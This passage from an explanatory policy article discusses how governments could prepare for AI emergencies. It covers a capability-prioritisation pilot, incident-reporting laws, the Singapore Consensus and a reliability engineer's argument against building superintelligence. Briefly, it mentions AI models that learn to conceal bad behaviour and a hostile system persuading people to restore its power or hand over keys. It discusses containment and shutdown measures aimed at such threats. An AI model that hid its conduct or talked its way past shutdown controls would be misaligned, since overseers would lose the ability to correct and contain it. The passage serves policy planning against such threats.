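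The method has three steps. Planners first collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, rather than the most likely ones. The pilot covers four groups of scenarios: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each group, three yes-or-no questions separate the scenarios. For loss of control, the questions are whether the AI capability is concentrated in a few places, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself.

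The next step is to list capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

Finally, a government chooses how to set priorities. It can, for example, favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, or consider only those that could decide the outcome.

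The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team rated each no more than twice. Within those limits, it produced three results:

- Raters thought that all but one of the capabilities would usually need preparation before a crisis.
- Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. When only decisive measures counted, though, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use led with 32%.
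- Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them.

If the last result holds up, partial preparation may achieve little. A government with a 90% chance of having each of 12 essential capabilities ready would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready, assuming the capabilities were independent. Biological and cyber incidents looked easier to handle because existing institutions could handle part of the response.

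These ratings are informed guesses about events that have never happened, and Mengesha and colleagues treat them mainly as a demonstration of the method. The ranking also depends on which scenarios the planners choose. Because the method does not weight scenarios by likelihood, a capability ranks higher if many of the chosen scenarios require it. An earlier American list had this problem, since 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

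The paper recommends that governments decide in advance which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI developers, cloud providers and allied regulators. These two recommendations depend little on the exact ratings. The paper cites research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic rather than before them.

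### What is in force and what is only proposed

Most of the existing arrangements deal with reporting incidents, and very few with stopping them:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI with reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, on reporting serious incidents | Applied from August 2026, probably with little effect yet |
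| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, with commitments from major developers to report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, which also has reporting duties | Applies from January 2027 |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Announced in September 2026 |
| Singapore Consensus on incident response | Research agenda |
| Scenario registry, AI capability list, national and international circuit breakers | Proposed |

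Few developers may have to report under Article 73 yet. Mengesha and colleagues give August 2026 as its starting date, but the article concerns high-risk AI systems, and in July the EU postponed its main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or later.

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promise to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, it was too early in February 2026 to judge whether the Code improved resilience.

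Reports help regulators learn from an incident, but they limit the harm only if the recipient can act quickly. The laws set out what companies must report but, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, not how governments should verify a report or contain the danger. Britain's process for assessing its national response capabilities could help with this. It covered all 23 capabilities in 2026, but it still lacks a set of AI scenarios to test them against.

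The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses resilience in a broader sense that includes defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. It finds that many measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Known spending on them is small compared with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Developers have limited reason to pay for these measures because they bear only part of the cost of an accident. Choosing measures is also difficult because AI that helps defenders find software flaws can help attackers too.

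The Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) came out of a meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. The 2025 edition grouped safety research into assessing risks, developing systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. Its priorities include shared incident reporting, faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also calls for research on how institutions recover from disruption.

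Bengio and colleagues also say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had. The incidents are therefore a reason to apply known preventive measures more consistently, as well as to prepare better fallbacks. The Consensus states research priorities and does not require any government or company to act.

According to Axios, the United States announced the incident channel with China after a summit between the two presidents. Its value will depend on arrangements such as who answers, what each side must report and how soon. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack, which would be useful even if neither country could help the other contain the accident. Each side has a reason to hide how capable its systems are, so the channel will probably work better for incidents that have already crossed a border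 than for early warnings.

### The case for not building it

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil, argues the opposite. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI, published the essay in a series whose writers speak only for themselves. The engineer accepts that people can and should mitigate harms from narrow AI, such as economic disruption or help with making weapons, but mostly doubts that anyone could mitigate a hostile superintelligence. The engineer therefore argues that effort should go into not building one until people know how to do so safely.

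The argument starts from the risk that other industries accept. The engineer roughly estimates that the largest single risk a well-run oil company routinely accepts is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Owners do not start an operation that could cause a catastrophe unless they can show that it is safe enough. For AI, the engineer cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, but thinks the chance is much higher.

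During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. A 5% risk is nearly 17,000 times as high. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together they would cut a 5% risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, still at least 16 times Compton's limit.

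The engineer also thinks it would be wise to restrict what an early system can reach, but that this would probably not reduce the risk even a hundredfold. The engineer makes clear that all these figures are guesses. The comparison with industry is also imperfect, because the survey figure covers a whole field over an unspecified period, while the oil industry figure covers one source of risk for one year.

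Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which people notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which people discover only when they need the equipment. A flat tyre is evident, but a flat spare may stay hidden for years. In the essay, the engineer applies this distinction to AI models that learn to conceal bad behaviour. It applies equally to an untested emergency plan, in which an outdated telephone number or a broken switch could go unnoticed until the crisis.

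### Which incidents each side has in mind

Gruetzemacher and the engineer disagree less than they seem to, and mainly over how many of the worst cases preparation could make recoverable. Like the engineer, Gruetzemacher has no response plan for a loss of control that people cannot reverse, and offers only measures that might keep a loss of control from becoming irreversible. The engineer supports mitigation for less capable systems.

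Gruetzemacher relies on work by RAND researchers who argue that even a superintelligence must obey physical and mathematical limits. For example, it could not break sound encryption by being clever or run on computers without power. This is a good reason to base controls on such limits. But Gruetzemacher acknowledges that persuasion would remain a threat. A system might convince someone to restore the power or hand over the key.

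If preparation made half of the otherwise irreversible cases recoverable, it would reduce the risk far less than a ban, which might reduce it a hundredfold. Preparation would still be worth having alongside a ban because the reductions multiply. If a ban lowered the risk from 5% to 0.05%, preparation would lower it further to 0.025%. The two measures compete only for money and political attention, and people would need the fallback if a ban failed.

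In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between a catastrophe and a permanent loss. They point out that even an unprecedented disaster does not automatically cause extinction, because people live in many places and may be able to adapt. An argument that nothing could help must therefore explain why recovery would fail as well as why prevention would. They also note that the same institutions may be responsible for both prevention and recovery, so a weak or captured government could cause both to fail.

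Plans for milder incidents would help in the worst case if they stopped a dangerous system before it became powerful or spread widely. Officials who had practised on smaller incidents would know whom to call and who could order a shutdown. The more capable the system is when officials notice it, the less this preparation would help, because the system may have anticipated the plan.

Emergency plans could also lead officials to use the wrong procedure. After an accident, a circuit breaker should be easy to reset so that services return quickly. But if officials mistook a hostile system's actions for an accident, a quick reset would give the system another chance to do harm. They should therefore restart systems in a restricted mode, as Gruetzemacher suggests, and keep the restrictions in place until they have established the cause.

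The other danger is that a plan could make people willing to build more dangerous systems. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of a permanent one. A plan that stops nine in ten recoverable catastrophes lowers their chance to 0.1%. If confidence in the plan leads governments to allow development that doubles the chance of a permanent catastrophe to 0.2%, the plan prevents nine recoverable catastrophes for every permanent one it adds. It would then do more harm than good if a permanent catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as a recoverable one, and most people would probably say it is.

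Governments can avoid this exchange by not counting an emergency plan as a reason to permit a more capable system unless tests show that the plan would work against that system. It makes sense to start with measures that both sides need. To enforce a ban on superintelligence or to contain an AI system that was already out of control, governments would have to know where the large data centres are, be able to cut their power and be able to reach other governments quickly.
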